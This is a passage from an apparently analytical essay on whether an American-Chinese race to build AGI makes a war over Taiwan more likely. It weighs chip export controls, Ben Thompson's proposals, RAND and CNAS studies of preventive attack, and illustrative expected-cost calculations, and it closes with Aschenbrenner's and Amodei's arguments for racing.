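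Thompson could reply that an advantage might come from running millions of copies of an AI to plan operations and guide weapons, rather than from a single breakthrough. In that case, new chips would matter for much longer. They are scarce now, and Wei told investors in January that cloud companies had named TSMC's chips, not electricity, as their bottleneck.

### What China would gain from the delay

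A delay helps China more if its own project keeps going. Suppose China starts with 2 million chips, has equally good software and needs the same 640 million. The United States finishes in three years without an attack, and in six if an attack at the start permanently stops its supply.

| Where China's chips come from | China finishes, no attack | China finishes, attack at the start | First to finish after the attack |
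|---|---|---|---|
| Its own plants, stock doubling every year | 4.2 years | 4.2 years | China |
| TSMC, stock doubling every year | 4.2 years | 8.3 years | United States |
| Its own plants, stock growing 25% a year | 6.3 years | 6.3 years | United States, narrowly |

In the first case, an attack lets China win a race it would otherwise lose. China would still finish slightly ahead if American replacement plants opened after three years. In the second, an attack delays the United States but delays China for longer. This is a numerical example of Thompson's deterrent, which works here even though the attack succeeds.

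In the third case, controls on chipmaking equipment might keep China from gaining much by attacking, but they would also leave it more than three years behind in peacetime instead of about one. A lead that large might frighten Beijing into attacking. The example leaves out the damage the war would do to China, so it overstates the appeal of attacking in every case.

### Selling chips and withholding the machines

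In his February 2025 Stratechery essay, Thompson proposes loosening controls on chips and tightening controls on the machines that make them. Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips, and TSMC could make chips designed by Chinese companies, including Huawei. He expects Huawei would choose TSMC's better chips over SMIC's if it could, despite what its founder has told Xi about not needing foreign manufacturers. SMIC would then have fewer orders and less urgency to improve.

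Thompson would meanwhile have Washington close the loopholes in its equipment rules. SMIC's most advanced process depends almost entirely on Western machines, so tighter rules would hold it back and increase China's need for Taiwan. He would also subsidise chip plants in the United States. He accepts the drawbacks of Chinese dependence on Taiwan because he thinks it is needed to keep the island safe until those plants are ready.

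Thompson acknowledges that his plan would "unleash China in terms of AI", and he calls some of its parts dangerous in isolation. Within days he was less sure. In the newsletter's weekly digest, Rangoola lists a follow-up with the summary "Ending the chip ban might be a mistake", along with the hope that people who want tighter controls will admit they could be wrong too. By March 2026 Thompson was recommending that China get chips "a generation or two behind" and access to TSMC.

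The equipment half has support from people who don't want to help Chinese AI. Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, who describes himself as a hawk, wants Congress to pass the MATCH Act (Schneider, Patel and Nanos, *Jensen Out, MATCH Act In?*). The bill aims to stop the Dutch firm ASML and the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron from selling China an older type of chipmaking machine (Programmable Mutter, *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*). SMIC uses machines of this type to make Huawei's AI chips. China might retaliate by withholding rare-earth metals.

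As in the stock-and-flow example, chips that China has already bought would keep running after an attack, just as American ones would. China would lose only future deliveries, and a government planning a war could stock up beforehand. Selling finished chips therefore deters an attack less than their total value suggests.

### Whether China wants to depend on Taiwan

Washington tried a version of the chip-sales half of Thompson's proposal. On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful AI chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan. According to ChinaTalk's *H200s Sale*, Beijing's only official response was a remark about mutual benefit through cooperation. Chinese commentators were divided.

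In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review applications to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case instead of presuming denial. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, an outside laboratory had to test the chips in the United States, and the government took a 25% tariff. Thompson welcomed the change. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's current Rubin chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, so the new policy came close to what he recommended in March.

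Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing accepted few of them. About 600,000 ended up in storage in Hong Kong because Chinese officials withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Nvidia's licensed sales to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. That figure covers the whole H200 family and does not show how many chips reached Chinese data centres. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, but did not explain why.

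Chinese regulators are also considering the rule that would keep Huawei, Alibaba and other firms from using foreign plants such as TSMC's. The United States then acted against the other half of Thompson's offer with a rule of 16 November, which requires any Chinese company to get an American licence before TSMC makes it a chip at 14 nanometres or better. That includes most modern processors. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, explained in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that even the smartphone maker Xiaomi would need a licence for a phone chip.

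Thompson can say that nobody has tried his plan. China was offered an older chip with a cap and a tariff, after years of restrictions had led it to expect more of them. He predicted in 2018 that such restrictions would push China to build its own industry. But China's refusal weakens his argument that Huawei's preference for better chips would restore China's dependence. Chinese companies want more computing power, but their government has held the chips back. A better chip would tempt the companies more, but it would give the government no reason to trust Washington to keep supplying it.

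China may already have depended on Taiwan more than the official rules implied. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms get two-fifths of their AI computing power by renting it abroad, and McGuire says China has had millions of chips made illicitly at TSMC. The November rule targets both practices. Without a licence, a foreign data centre can rent Chinese firms only the equivalent of about 800 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though the limit does not apply inside the United States. If Washington enforces the rule, it will probably reduce China's dependence on Taiwan's plants by more than the H200 permission increased it.

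Nvidia's position may change again. Jensen Huang, its chief executive and the loudest advocate of sales to China, resigned on 12 November. Thompson (2026), in *Obituaries*, blamed his fall on the fight over chip controls more than on the personal scandal that prompted it. Huang was back in charge eleven days later, according to O'Byrne (2026), in *But China?*

### Pressure instead of destruction

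Beijing could also respond to a growing American lead by looking for something to bargain with. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, says in a summary of its essay in Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* that as the United States tightens its controls, "a cornered China will hunt for leverage", potentially in the Taiwan Strait. To use the chip plants as leverage, China would have to leave them intact, because it could not offer to spare them after destroying them. Inspecting cargo ships or blockading the island for a few weeks would put pressure on Washington while leaving room for a deal.

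This threat does not depend on the delay being long enough to win a race, because even a short interruption would hurt American companies that already cannot get enough chips. An interruption is also easier to reverse than a missile strike, so it might appeal to leaders who are unsure how close AGI is.

So far China has relied on other kinds of leverage. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick cite its 2025 controls on exports of rare-earth metals and magnets as a sign that it was growing more willing to escalate. After the November 2026 rule, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures without naming any, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The large naval deployment that autumn began weeks before the rule came out, so it cannot have been a response.

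Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warn that China's economic leverage may shrink over time, which could make force look more useful. They also worry about the timing of political events. The Communist Party congress in late 2027 may be Xi's last as leader, and the United States and Taiwan both hold presidential elections in 2028. Many AI executives expect AGI in those same years. This timing would make a crisis harder to manage, but China's restraint so far suggests that it would try economic pressure before military pressure.

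### Why China wants Taiwan

Sherry Hsiao, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, thinks the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance much more for Washington than for Beijing. Xi has tied his legacy to bringing the island under Communist Party rule, and she thinks Beijing would want unification regardless of the economic benefit.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks China would invade to get chips, but a weaker one to Thompson, who thinks China might attack to deprive the United States of them. China's plan to avoid foreign plants even supports his case, because China would lose less if TSMC were destroyed. The plan may be purely defensive, since Washington has cut off Chinese firms before, but it has the same effect on *K*.

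Hsiao's point raises a different difficulty for Thompson. If Chinese leaders care about Taiwan for reasons of history and legitimacy, they may be willing to accept very large losses to gain control of it, and losing TSMC's chips would be a small part of those losses. Bloomberg Economics expects a war to reduce China's output by 11% in the first year. Losing Nvidia chips it needed would add to the damage, but a leader prepared to accept the rest might accept this too.

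Still, China has wanted Taiwan for more than 75 years without invading, which suggests that the likely consequences of an invasion affect when it acts, even if they do not change its aim. Hsiao seems to accept this, since she thinks Washington should use its dependence on Taiwan to make a business case for stability there, including to Beijing. Chip policy could bring an attack forward or delay it, but it is unlikely to determine whether China gives up its claim.

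### Chips for China's armed forces

Supporters of export controls object that Thompson's plan would strengthen the military he wants to deter. According to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, the Chinese military is already applying AI to autonomous weapons, operational planning and battlefield simulations. A chip shortage has also slowed Chinese AI. DeepSeek, for example, had to delay a model because it lacked computing power. More chips would relieve that shortage for both civilian companies and the military.

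Culpium's *Steelmanning Trump's Backflip on Nvidia Sales to China* is by a columnist in Taipei, which would feel the consequences of a mistake first. He makes the case for the H200 sales as fairly as he can but still concludes that Washington should not give its main adversary such "powerful digital weapons".

This objection is also about the risk of war. If AI helped China find American submarines or land troops more efficiently, China would expect to lose less in a war and be more likely to win. Chip sales would then lower *K* by strengthening China's military, while raising it by making China more dependent. The military gain would also last longer, because chips already delivered would keep working after an attack, and China's dependence would matter only for future deliveries.

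Thompson admitted on TBPN that letting China have powerful AI is "in a vacuum, not a good thing", but he argues that China would be more dangerous if America had such AI and it did not. Whether that is right depends on how large the gap is. Selling China older chips might keep it close enough to feel secure without letting it catch up, but nobody knows how large an American lead Beijing would tolerate, and enough chips to reassure it might also be enough to matter on a battlefield.

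### What the risk of war implies for export controls

The risk of war is a poor reason to sell China the best AI chips. Selling them would make an attack on Taiwan less likely only if Beijing let its companies rely on the chips, and it has mostly refused. The chips would also help the Chinese military whether or not the sales deterred an attack. The case for restricting them therefore has to depend mainly on what China could do with them.

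The argument for letting Chinese firms use TSMC is stronger for chips that have little to do with AI. A phone chip for Xiaomi gives China a reason to keep the plants running and adds almost nothing to China's ability to train large models. The November rule requires a licence for such chips rather than banning them, so the Commerce Department could approve phone chips and refuse AI chips. It would have to check the designs carefully, because the rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from disguising AI chips as something else.

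The risk of war gives some support to controls on chipmaking equipment, because they reduce what China could gain if Taiwan's chip plants stopped producing. But these controls also widen the American lead, so they are safest when China can still get some chips from abroad. Thompson warns against tightening controls on machines, finished chips, rented computing and access to TSMC all at once, because that leaves China with less to lose from an attack and more to fear from waiting. Washington moved towards this combination in November.

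Each percentage point of war risk amounts to about $106 billion in expected lost output, so a policy that raised the risk by half a point would cost about $53 billion, before counting deaths. But it is not clear whether selling AI chips would raise the risk or lower it, so we can't use this estimate to decide whether to sell them. The possible loss is still large enough to justify cheaper precautions, such as licensing harmless chips and telling Beijing what the controls are meant to prevent.

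The argument is also temporary, because it would weaken if American companies could get enough chips elsewhere or already had enough installed to build AGI. Evidence that Chinese leaders link chip controls to the timing of an attack would strengthen it considerably. Thompson offers none, and the public American intelligence assessment of March 2026 finds no fixed timetable for unification that the controls could have brought forward.

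## Would a state that is losing the race attack?

The Manhattan Trap and Thompson's essays both assume that a government that expects to lose the race might choose war instead. Burdette and Demelash (2025), researchers at the American research institute RAND, examine that assumption using a framework for preventive war in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They judge that the absolute probability of war is low, and they think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

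They leave the technology aside, suppose that rapid progress towards AGI continues, and ask how this would affect international stability. Because they write about AGI, their analysis does not rely on the superintelligence that worries Katzke and Futerman.

### What makes a preventive attack more likely

A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has four main variables. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes them:

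- the shift in the balance of power that leaders expect
- how well an attack, or some other preventive step, would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger

A state that is losing the race is most likely to attack when its leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they expect these changes to come fast and the first state to keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, its leaders may think they have time to catch up. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, gives one reason to expect slow change. A state that built AGI would still have to find uses for it that worked and cost less than the alternatives, and sometimes it would fail.

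An attack on a rival's AI programme would also be hard to carry out. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably never be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to strike.

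Taiwan is an easier target than the American mainland because its chip plants stand in a few clusters on one island, within range of Chinese missiles. But Beijing would still have to guess when to act, and an attack there would gain it less than destroying American data centres would, because chips already installed would keep running.

Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading out and hardening data centres so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. This would discourage an attack on the United States, but if American companies kept buying their chips from Taiwan, the island would become the weakest remaining point. Clark reads the advice as also covering supply chains, which is the part that matters most for Taiwan.

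According to the RAND study, leaders would "roll the iron dice" only if they believed both that force could prevent the rival's dominance and that it would not lead to a general war that ruined them anyway. A strike on Taiwan might look more limited than a strike on Texas, which would make the second belief easier to hold. But because of American strategic ambiguity, Chinese leaders cannot rule out a general war.

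Taiwan probably adds to the danger mostly by making conflict seem inevitable. China and the United States have been preparing to fight over the island for decades, so Chinese planners would not need AGI to imagine a war with America. They might also expect a much stronger United States to support formal independence for Taiwan. The dispute gives Chinese leaders a specific demand to fear from an American lead in AI, which would otherwise be a general worry.

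### The leader may be the likelier attacker

If the United States built AGI while China was a year behind, it might attack the Chinese project to protect its monopoly. According to the RAND study, such an attack is relatively more likely than a Chinese attack to stop the United States from building AGI. This makes sense because the United States would have seen what AGI could do, while China would have had to go to war based on a forecast. AGI might also strengthen American forces, which would reduce their losses in an attack.

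Past behaviour suggests that even the leader in a race would hesitate to attack. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, and decided against it. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, but neither country could answer with nuclear weapons, and China now can. Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that a state might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Washington chose a naval blockade over air strikes in that crisis, and a Chinese government alarmed by American AI might likewise prefer a blockade of Taiwan to air strikes.

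An American attack on Chinese data centres could spill over into a war over Taiwan. China has prepared for decades to fight in the Taiwan Strait, and it could retaliate there against American forces or against the chip plants that supply American AI. Chinese leaders who expected an American attack would have another reason to act first.

The finding weakens the claim that a losing China would attack, but it also gives critics of racing a different objection, that a United States that won might be tempted to start the war itself. Because this risk depends on American choices, a government that wants to race could reduce it by deciding in advance not to attack a Chinese project, although Beijing might not believe it.

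### Whether China is racing, and when the danger would peak

If China is not pursuing AGI, there is no Chinese project for the United States to attack. CNAS considers four interpretations of the evidence from China and concludes that the truth is a messy and still-developing mix of them. AGI is rising among Beijing's AI priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for Chinese researchers that it is in Silicon Valley, and CNAS thinks it might never be.

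This suggests that Beijing is paying enough attention to AGI that an American breakthrough would worry it, but has not staked the country's future on getting there first. A government in that position may be content to follow closely and use what others invent.

The table's first column lists CNAS's four phases of the path to AGI. The other columns combine those phases with the RAND finding and the earlier chip arithmetic, assuming the United States is ahead.

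| Phase | Who has the stronger motive to attack | What an attack on Taiwan's fabs would do to American AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both states are pursuing AGI | China, if it expects to fall far behind | Delay it most, because the project still needs years of new chips |
| The United States is on the cusp | China | Delay it little, because most of the chips are installed |
| Only the United States has AGI | The United States, to keep its monopoly | Slow the spread of AGI through the economy and the armed forces |
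| Both states have AGI | Neither, on this ground | Reduce how much AI the United States can run |

China's motive and opportunity to attack come at different times here, as they did in the Manhattan Trap argument. CNAS adds that the phases may blur, because AGI might not arrive at a distinct or visible moment. Blurring would make it harder for either government to decide that the time had come to attack. It could also lead a government to mistake which phase it was in.

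The CNAS report recommends that American officials use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how Washington might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. Intervention need not mean bombing, and the exercise might persuade officials that most of the options are bad. But if Beijing learned of the exercise, it would have evidence for the belief that conflict is inevitable. The exercise would be more useful if it included China's response around Taiwan instead of stopping once the Chinese project had been disabled.

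CNAS also advises the United States to prepare to copy or steal AGI if China gets it first. This is in tension with its advice about intervening, because a state that can steal a technology has less reason to go to war over it. China could also copy or steal American AGI, and if the American government set out to make theft impossible, China would have fewer peaceful ways to catch up.

### What AGI might not change

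A leader need not expect to lose everything if a rival builds AGI first, the political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025). A nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. This makes a nuclear state too dangerous to invade, whatever the balance of other forces, and Fearon doubts that AGI would change this.

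His example is North Korea, which has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons still make it quite secure against invasion. Despite its enormous military advantage, America has not been able to make North Korea stop developing nuclear weapons.

Fearon imagines an argument with someone who thinks AGI could cancel the protection that nuclear weapons give. If AGI could break into a country's nuclear command system, the country could disconnect that system from outside networks. If AGI could build a perfect missile shield, the country could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's territory in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs. To the suggestion that AGI could detect all the smuggling, Fearon replies, "That would really be something." Anyone can win such an argument by inventing another power for AGI. He adds that if AGI did have godlike powers, racing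 to build it would make little sense, because nothing could make it safe to trust even one's own government with them.

He also thinks even a superintelligence would face limits. A first strike against another country's nuclear forces needs an enormous number of things to go right, and nobody can test it against the real target beforehand. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, an AI cannot know the result until the order goes out. New weapons also take time, because even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories and thousands of decisions by people who want different things.

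If Fearon is right, losing the race would do China far less harm. The harm from American dominance is *L* in the condition for an attack on Taiwan, *r* × *L* + *B* > *K*, so China would have much less reason to attack the fabs. Fearon concludes that the prospect of AGI does not justify preemptive attacks or an intensive arms race. He concedes, though, that AGI might weaken a country's existing nuclear deterrent, and that trying to restore it could be dangerous.

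His argument doesn't fully apply to Taiwan, because Taiwan has no nuclear weapons. American AGI could leave China itself secure and still make the island much harder to conquer, for example by giving its defenders better drones. Chinese leaders might then think they were losing their chance to take Taiwan.

An invented example shows when this would lead to war. Beijing values Taiwan at 90 and loses nothing else from American AGI. It can fight now, fight in ten years or never fight, and it chooses the option that leaves it best off.

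| Cost to China of a war now | Cost in ten years, without a race | Cost in ten years, with a race | Choice without a race | Choice with a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 70 | 120 | War in ten years | War now |
| 100 | 80 | 120 | War in ten years | No war |
| 130 | 110 | 150 | No war | No war |

If Beijing's losses from a war now would be 85, it already prefers war to never having Taiwan, and it is waiting only because its losses will be smaller later. The race removes that reason to wait. If its losses would be 100, Beijing is waiting for war to become worthwhile, and the race prevents the war.

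Fear of losing the chance to take Taiwan would lead China to attack only if its leaders already thought a war today was worth fighting. American intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that Chinese officials see a high risk of failure in an amphibious invasion. This makes it more likely that racing would prevent an invasion or have no effect on whether China invades. But a blockade might be low-risk enough for China that racing could provoke one.

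### Acting on a mistaken belief

Fearon's argument can reassure only leaders who accept it. In another chapter of the same volume, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. A government might attack if it feared its rival would soon be able to launch a disarming strike, even if no AI could make such a strike possible. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, warns in his chapter that such a government may feel an "imperative to strike first", and he names Taiwan as a potential flash point.

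According to Clark, if government advisers persuade leaders that AGI will transform the balance of power, the leaders may prepare for it sensibly, but they may also become more willing to attack.

Mueller describes three ways to prevent attacks on AGI projects, and they do not all suit Taiwan equally well:

- *Protection* means hardening or hiding facilities so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed. Taiwan's fabs are large, fragile and impossible to hide, so protecting them largely means having other plants elsewhere.
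- *Threats of retaliation* work best when everyone knows who attacked. A missile strike on a fab would leave no doubt. A customs inspection by the Chinese coast guard would be ambiguous enough to make a threat hard to carry out.
- *Reassurance* means making peace more attractive, for example through transparency or by sharing technology. Thompson's proposal to let Chinese firms use TSMC belongs here.

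Protecting an AGI project can make it harder to reassure Beijing. Hiding the project makes it harder to attack, but if it is further from success than Beijing fears, hiding it also stops Beijing from finding that out. Defending data centres strongly while being somewhat open about their purpose would avoid most of this problem.

Sarah Kreps, another contributor, thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period in which neither side knows how close the other is to AGI. A faster and more transparent race could shorten that period. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is itself the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. The volume's editors ask whether competitive pressure would make transparency less likely. It probably would, because companies and armed forces tend to keep their most valuable advances secret. A race could therefore shorten the uncertain period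 while making it more confusing.

### What exercises and models can add

RAND has also used a series of exercises to explore how the United States government should respond the day after someone develops AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one scenario from the series, "Two Moonshots." Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they understood AGI to be. Those who thought it gave an advantage to the first state that got it wanted a more aggressive response, which would require cutting short the government's normal procedures.

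This modestly supports the idea that beliefs drive the danger. It also suggests that a government that believed in a decisive advantage might skip the procedures that usually slow a decision to use force. But a more aggressive response can mean many things short of an attack, and advice to Washington is weak evidence of what Beijing would do.

Katzke and Futerman rely on a different war game, in which states that had fallen behind regularly fought the leader. The designers of such a game decide how powerful AGI is and how much players know about each other's progress, which are two of the variables that matter most in the RAND study. If they assume that the first state to get AGI wins everything, players who are losing will naturally become desperate. Games are more useful for finding options that planners had missed, such as a blockade that stays just below the threshold for American intervention,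 than for estimating how often states fight.

Game theory has a similar limit, but its assumptions are easier to see. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a series of increasingly complicated games. In the simplest, a prisoner's dilemma, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but they sabotage each other instead.

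Root then adds AGI "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. The effect of repeated rounds is surprising because they usually help people cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. Repetition may not help in a race because one side might win outright and never face punishment.

Cooperation becomes possible in the last version of Root's model, which includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as AI misuse or loss of control. His starting point matters for Taiwan because sabotage is the model's normal result even before anyone considers a strike. Two countries that regularly damage each other's AI projects would have more incidents to manage, and some could coincide with a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The model gives no probability that such an incident would lead to war.

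### Weighing the added risk against the gain

None of this work estimates how much an AGI race adds to the chance of a war over Taiwan, so any calculation has to start from assumptions. The rule itself is simple. Racing is worse than not racing, on this count alone, when

added risk × cost of war > expected gain from racing

If racing adds two percentage points to the chance of a war that would cost $10 trillion, its expected cost is $200 billion. Suppose that racing also raises America's chance of reaching AGI first by ten percentage points, and that being first instead of second is worth $5 trillion. The expected gain is then $500 billion, more than the expected cost. Racing would have a net cost only if it added more than five percentage points to the risk of war.

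The result depends heavily on what the cost of war includes. The $10 trillion figure leaves out deaths. If a war killed a million people, and each life counted for $10 million, roughly the value American regulators use, the cost would double to $20 trillion. A 5% chance that the war turned nuclear, with damage of $200 trillion, would add another $10 trillion. At $30 trillion, the same two-point increase in the risk of war would have an expected cost of $600 billion, and racing would no longer be worthwhile. The largest increase in risk that racing could justify would fall from five points to about 1.7.

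Whether the race is worth the risk also depends on whose gains and losses count. On Bloomberg's estimates, America's first-year loss from a war would be about $2 trillion. An American government that cared only about its own economy would therefore value two percentage points of added risk at about $40 billion, far below the $500 billion gain. For the world as a whole, the added risk still costs $200 billion, but part of America's gain may be China's loss. If $4 trillion of the $5 trillion came at China's expense, the world's expected gain would be only $100 billion, half the cost of the added risk.

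The danger of racing depends on how decisive Beijing thinks AGI will be, and the gain depends on how decisive it really is, so the two are linked. In the next table, racing adds two percentage points to the risk of war if Beijing believes AGI will be decisive and 0.2 points if it does not. Racing again improves America's chance of being first by ten points, and a war costs $10 trillion.

| What being first is really worth | Beijing believes AGI is decisive | Beijing does not |
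|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion | $300 billion gain | $480 billion gain |
| $0.5 trillion | $150 billion loss | $30 billion gain |

On these numbers, racing does worst when AGI matters less than Beijing fears. This would happen if nuclear weapons still protected China but its leaders were not sure of it, which is the case that Fearon's and Mueller's arguments together make most plausible. American officials make this situation more likely when they exaggerate what AGI will do for the United States.

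Racing could also lower the risk of war, as in the earlier example, where a race that made Taiwan harder to conquer prevented a war that China would otherwise have fought later. If racing reduced the chance of war by one percentage point, it would save an expected $100 billion, and the risk of war would be a reason to race.

Kreps's argument gives a second way this could happen. Suppose the uncertain period before AGI would last ten years without a race and carry an extra 0.3% chance of war each year, for a total of about 3%. If racing shortened the period to four years but raised the yearly chance to 0.5%, the total would fall to about 2%. If racing raised the yearly chance to 1%, the total would be about 4%, one percentage point higher than without a race. The totals with and without a race would be equal at a yearly chance of 0.75%, two and a half times the original.

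Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth. Someone who thinks racing is equally likely to raise the risk of war by two points or lower it by one should count an average increase of half a point, or $50 billion. That cost matters, but it is too small to settle whether a country should try to build AGI. The risk of war would settle it only if someone could show that racing adds more than a few points, or that being first is worth much less than its advocates claim.

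A government might race even after concluding that the expected losses outweigh the gains. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a contest in which players race despite expecting a net loss, because they expect to lose more by coming second. "Preemption" in this model means deploying AGI first, not attacking anyone. For example, if each country expected to lose $100 billion by racing and $400 billion by letting its rival win, both would race, although both would prefer that neither did. The case for talks is strongest in this situation, because neither country can improve its position by stopping alone.

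The same rule can test individual policies, and some do better than racing as a whole. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry more resilient instead of trying to win the race or restrict its pace. Spare chips and back-up suppliers would reduce what China could achieve by attacking Taiwan, without threatening China's survival. Ordinary data centres that serve businesses also pass the test easily, since most of their economic value does not depend on beating China.

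The calculation does not support export controls whose only purpose is to make an American lead look permanent, because, according to the RAND study, a lead that looks permanent would tempt a rival to attack.

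## How advocates of racing answer the war argument

Nobody has measured how much an AGI race adds to the chance of a war over Taiwan, so advocates can argue that it adds nothing or that it makes war less likely. Their replies rest on assumptions about how powerful AI will be and how Beijing makes decisions, and some of those assumptions conflict.

### An American lead as a deterrent

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence about a year later, and thought superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage by speeding up every field of science and technology. Kannegieter (2024), who doubts the forecast, quotes his claim that "the free world's very survival" is at stake.

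The Pentagon says China is preparing to be able to win a fight over Taiwan by 2027. Aschenbrenner thought AGI could be built by the same year, and so might arrive during a world war. On his premises, that is a reason to hurry, because the side with the stronger AI would win the war or prevent it.

Prasad and Welch apply this reasoning to Taiwan in *AI Race*, a ChinaTalk essay answering the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. They compare AI competition to running from a bear with a friend, where you have to stay ahead of the friend the whole time, rather than to a marathon, where only the final order counts. If the United States fell behind even briefly, they argue, Xi might see a short-lived chance to take Taiwan. A lasting American lead would deny him that chance. It would also give America the stronger economy, which they think decides long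 wars, as it did in the Second World War.

Some advocates of racing take the idea of a "now or never" moment from the historian Nick Mulder, who calls it "temporal claustrophobia". But his examples support the war argument just as well. Some Chinese Nationalists wanted to fight Japan in 1937 because they expected Japan to get stronger every year. Japan's leaders attacked the United States in 1941 because they expected to become more dependent on it. Both groups favored war because they thought their position would get worse, and a Chinese government watching an American lead grow would be in a similar position.

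A large lead makes a rival less willing to attack today, but if the rival expects the lead to grow, it also has less reason to wait. Prasad and Welch concentrate on the first effect, while their other main example, the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914, shows the second. They write that the new British battleship *Dreadnought* terrified the Germans, and that the Kaiser said he would rather fight when a British official asked him to build fewer ships.

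A lead in AI also deters an attack on Taiwan only if Beijing expects Washington to use it there. The United States had overwhelming technological superiority over the Taliban and still left Afghanistan in 2021. American policy is deliberately ambiguous about whether the United States would defend Taiwan, and better AI would not make it clearer. Giving Taiwan more drones and missiles would deter an attack whether or not the United States intervened, and would not require AGI.

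Aschenbrenner's own forecasts also raise doubts about how long a lead would last. He predicted in 2024 that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He also expected open-source models to fall away, which *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) calls the clearest miss among his eight main predictions. If Chinese companies can steal, copy or download models close to the best American ones, the American lead will be short, which would frighten Beijing less but also deter it less.

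### Lead first, then offer terms

Dario Amodei's version of the race offers China an alternative to fighting. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that democracies form an "entente" to take the lead in AI. They would use their military superiority as a threat and a share in AI's benefits as an incentive. More and more countries would join, until even the coalition's adversaries were better off accepting its terms than fighting.

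Amodei's position on chips has hardly changed since. At Davos in January 2026, he compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and put the American lead at "many years", according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). A week later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that chips are the main bottleneck to powerful AI and that China is several years behind in making the best ones in quantity. In his view, powerful AI will probably arrive within those years, so selling chips now would help China at the worst possible time.

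He also would not settle for a balance of power, because AI can help build better AI, so whoever leads may pull further ahead. He does not trust nuclear weapons to protect the country that falls behind, because powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who run nuclear forces, or attack the satellites that detect launches.

This is a reasonable worry for an American, but a Chinese official could read the same paragraph and draw the same conclusion about an American lead. If the nuclear deterrent is too uncertain for Washington to rely on, it is also too uncertain for Beijing. Amodei wants a coalition with "predominance" that could "contain" autocracies, which is close to what China would fight to prevent, according to the Manhattan Trap argument. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that democracies need enough AI to deter aggression, but asks how China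 would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

The terms are meant to answer that question. They could reduce the danger by making American dominance less bad for China, but only if Beijing believed the United States would keep its word after it had won. The earlier condition for an attack, *r* × *L* + *B* > *K*, shows how much belief is needed. In an invented example:

- Beijing values taking Taiwan at 60 and expects to lose 100 from a war.
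- An attack would cut the chance of American dominance by five percentage points.
- Dominance would cost China 1,000 without the terms and 300 with them.

Without an offer, the expected gain from attacking is 60 + 5% × 1,000 = 110, so Beijing attacks. With an offer, Beijing holds back if it thinks there is at least a 29% chance that Washington will honour it. If Beijing values Taiwan at 80, that threshold rises to 86%. The offer works best when China is not close to attacking anyway.

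An offer is also most believable while China still has some power to resist, because nothing can force the United States to honour the terms after it has won. Amodei's plan is therefore risky, since the coalition would win superiority before its adversaries accept. Sharing some benefits early would give Beijing evidence that the rest would follow.

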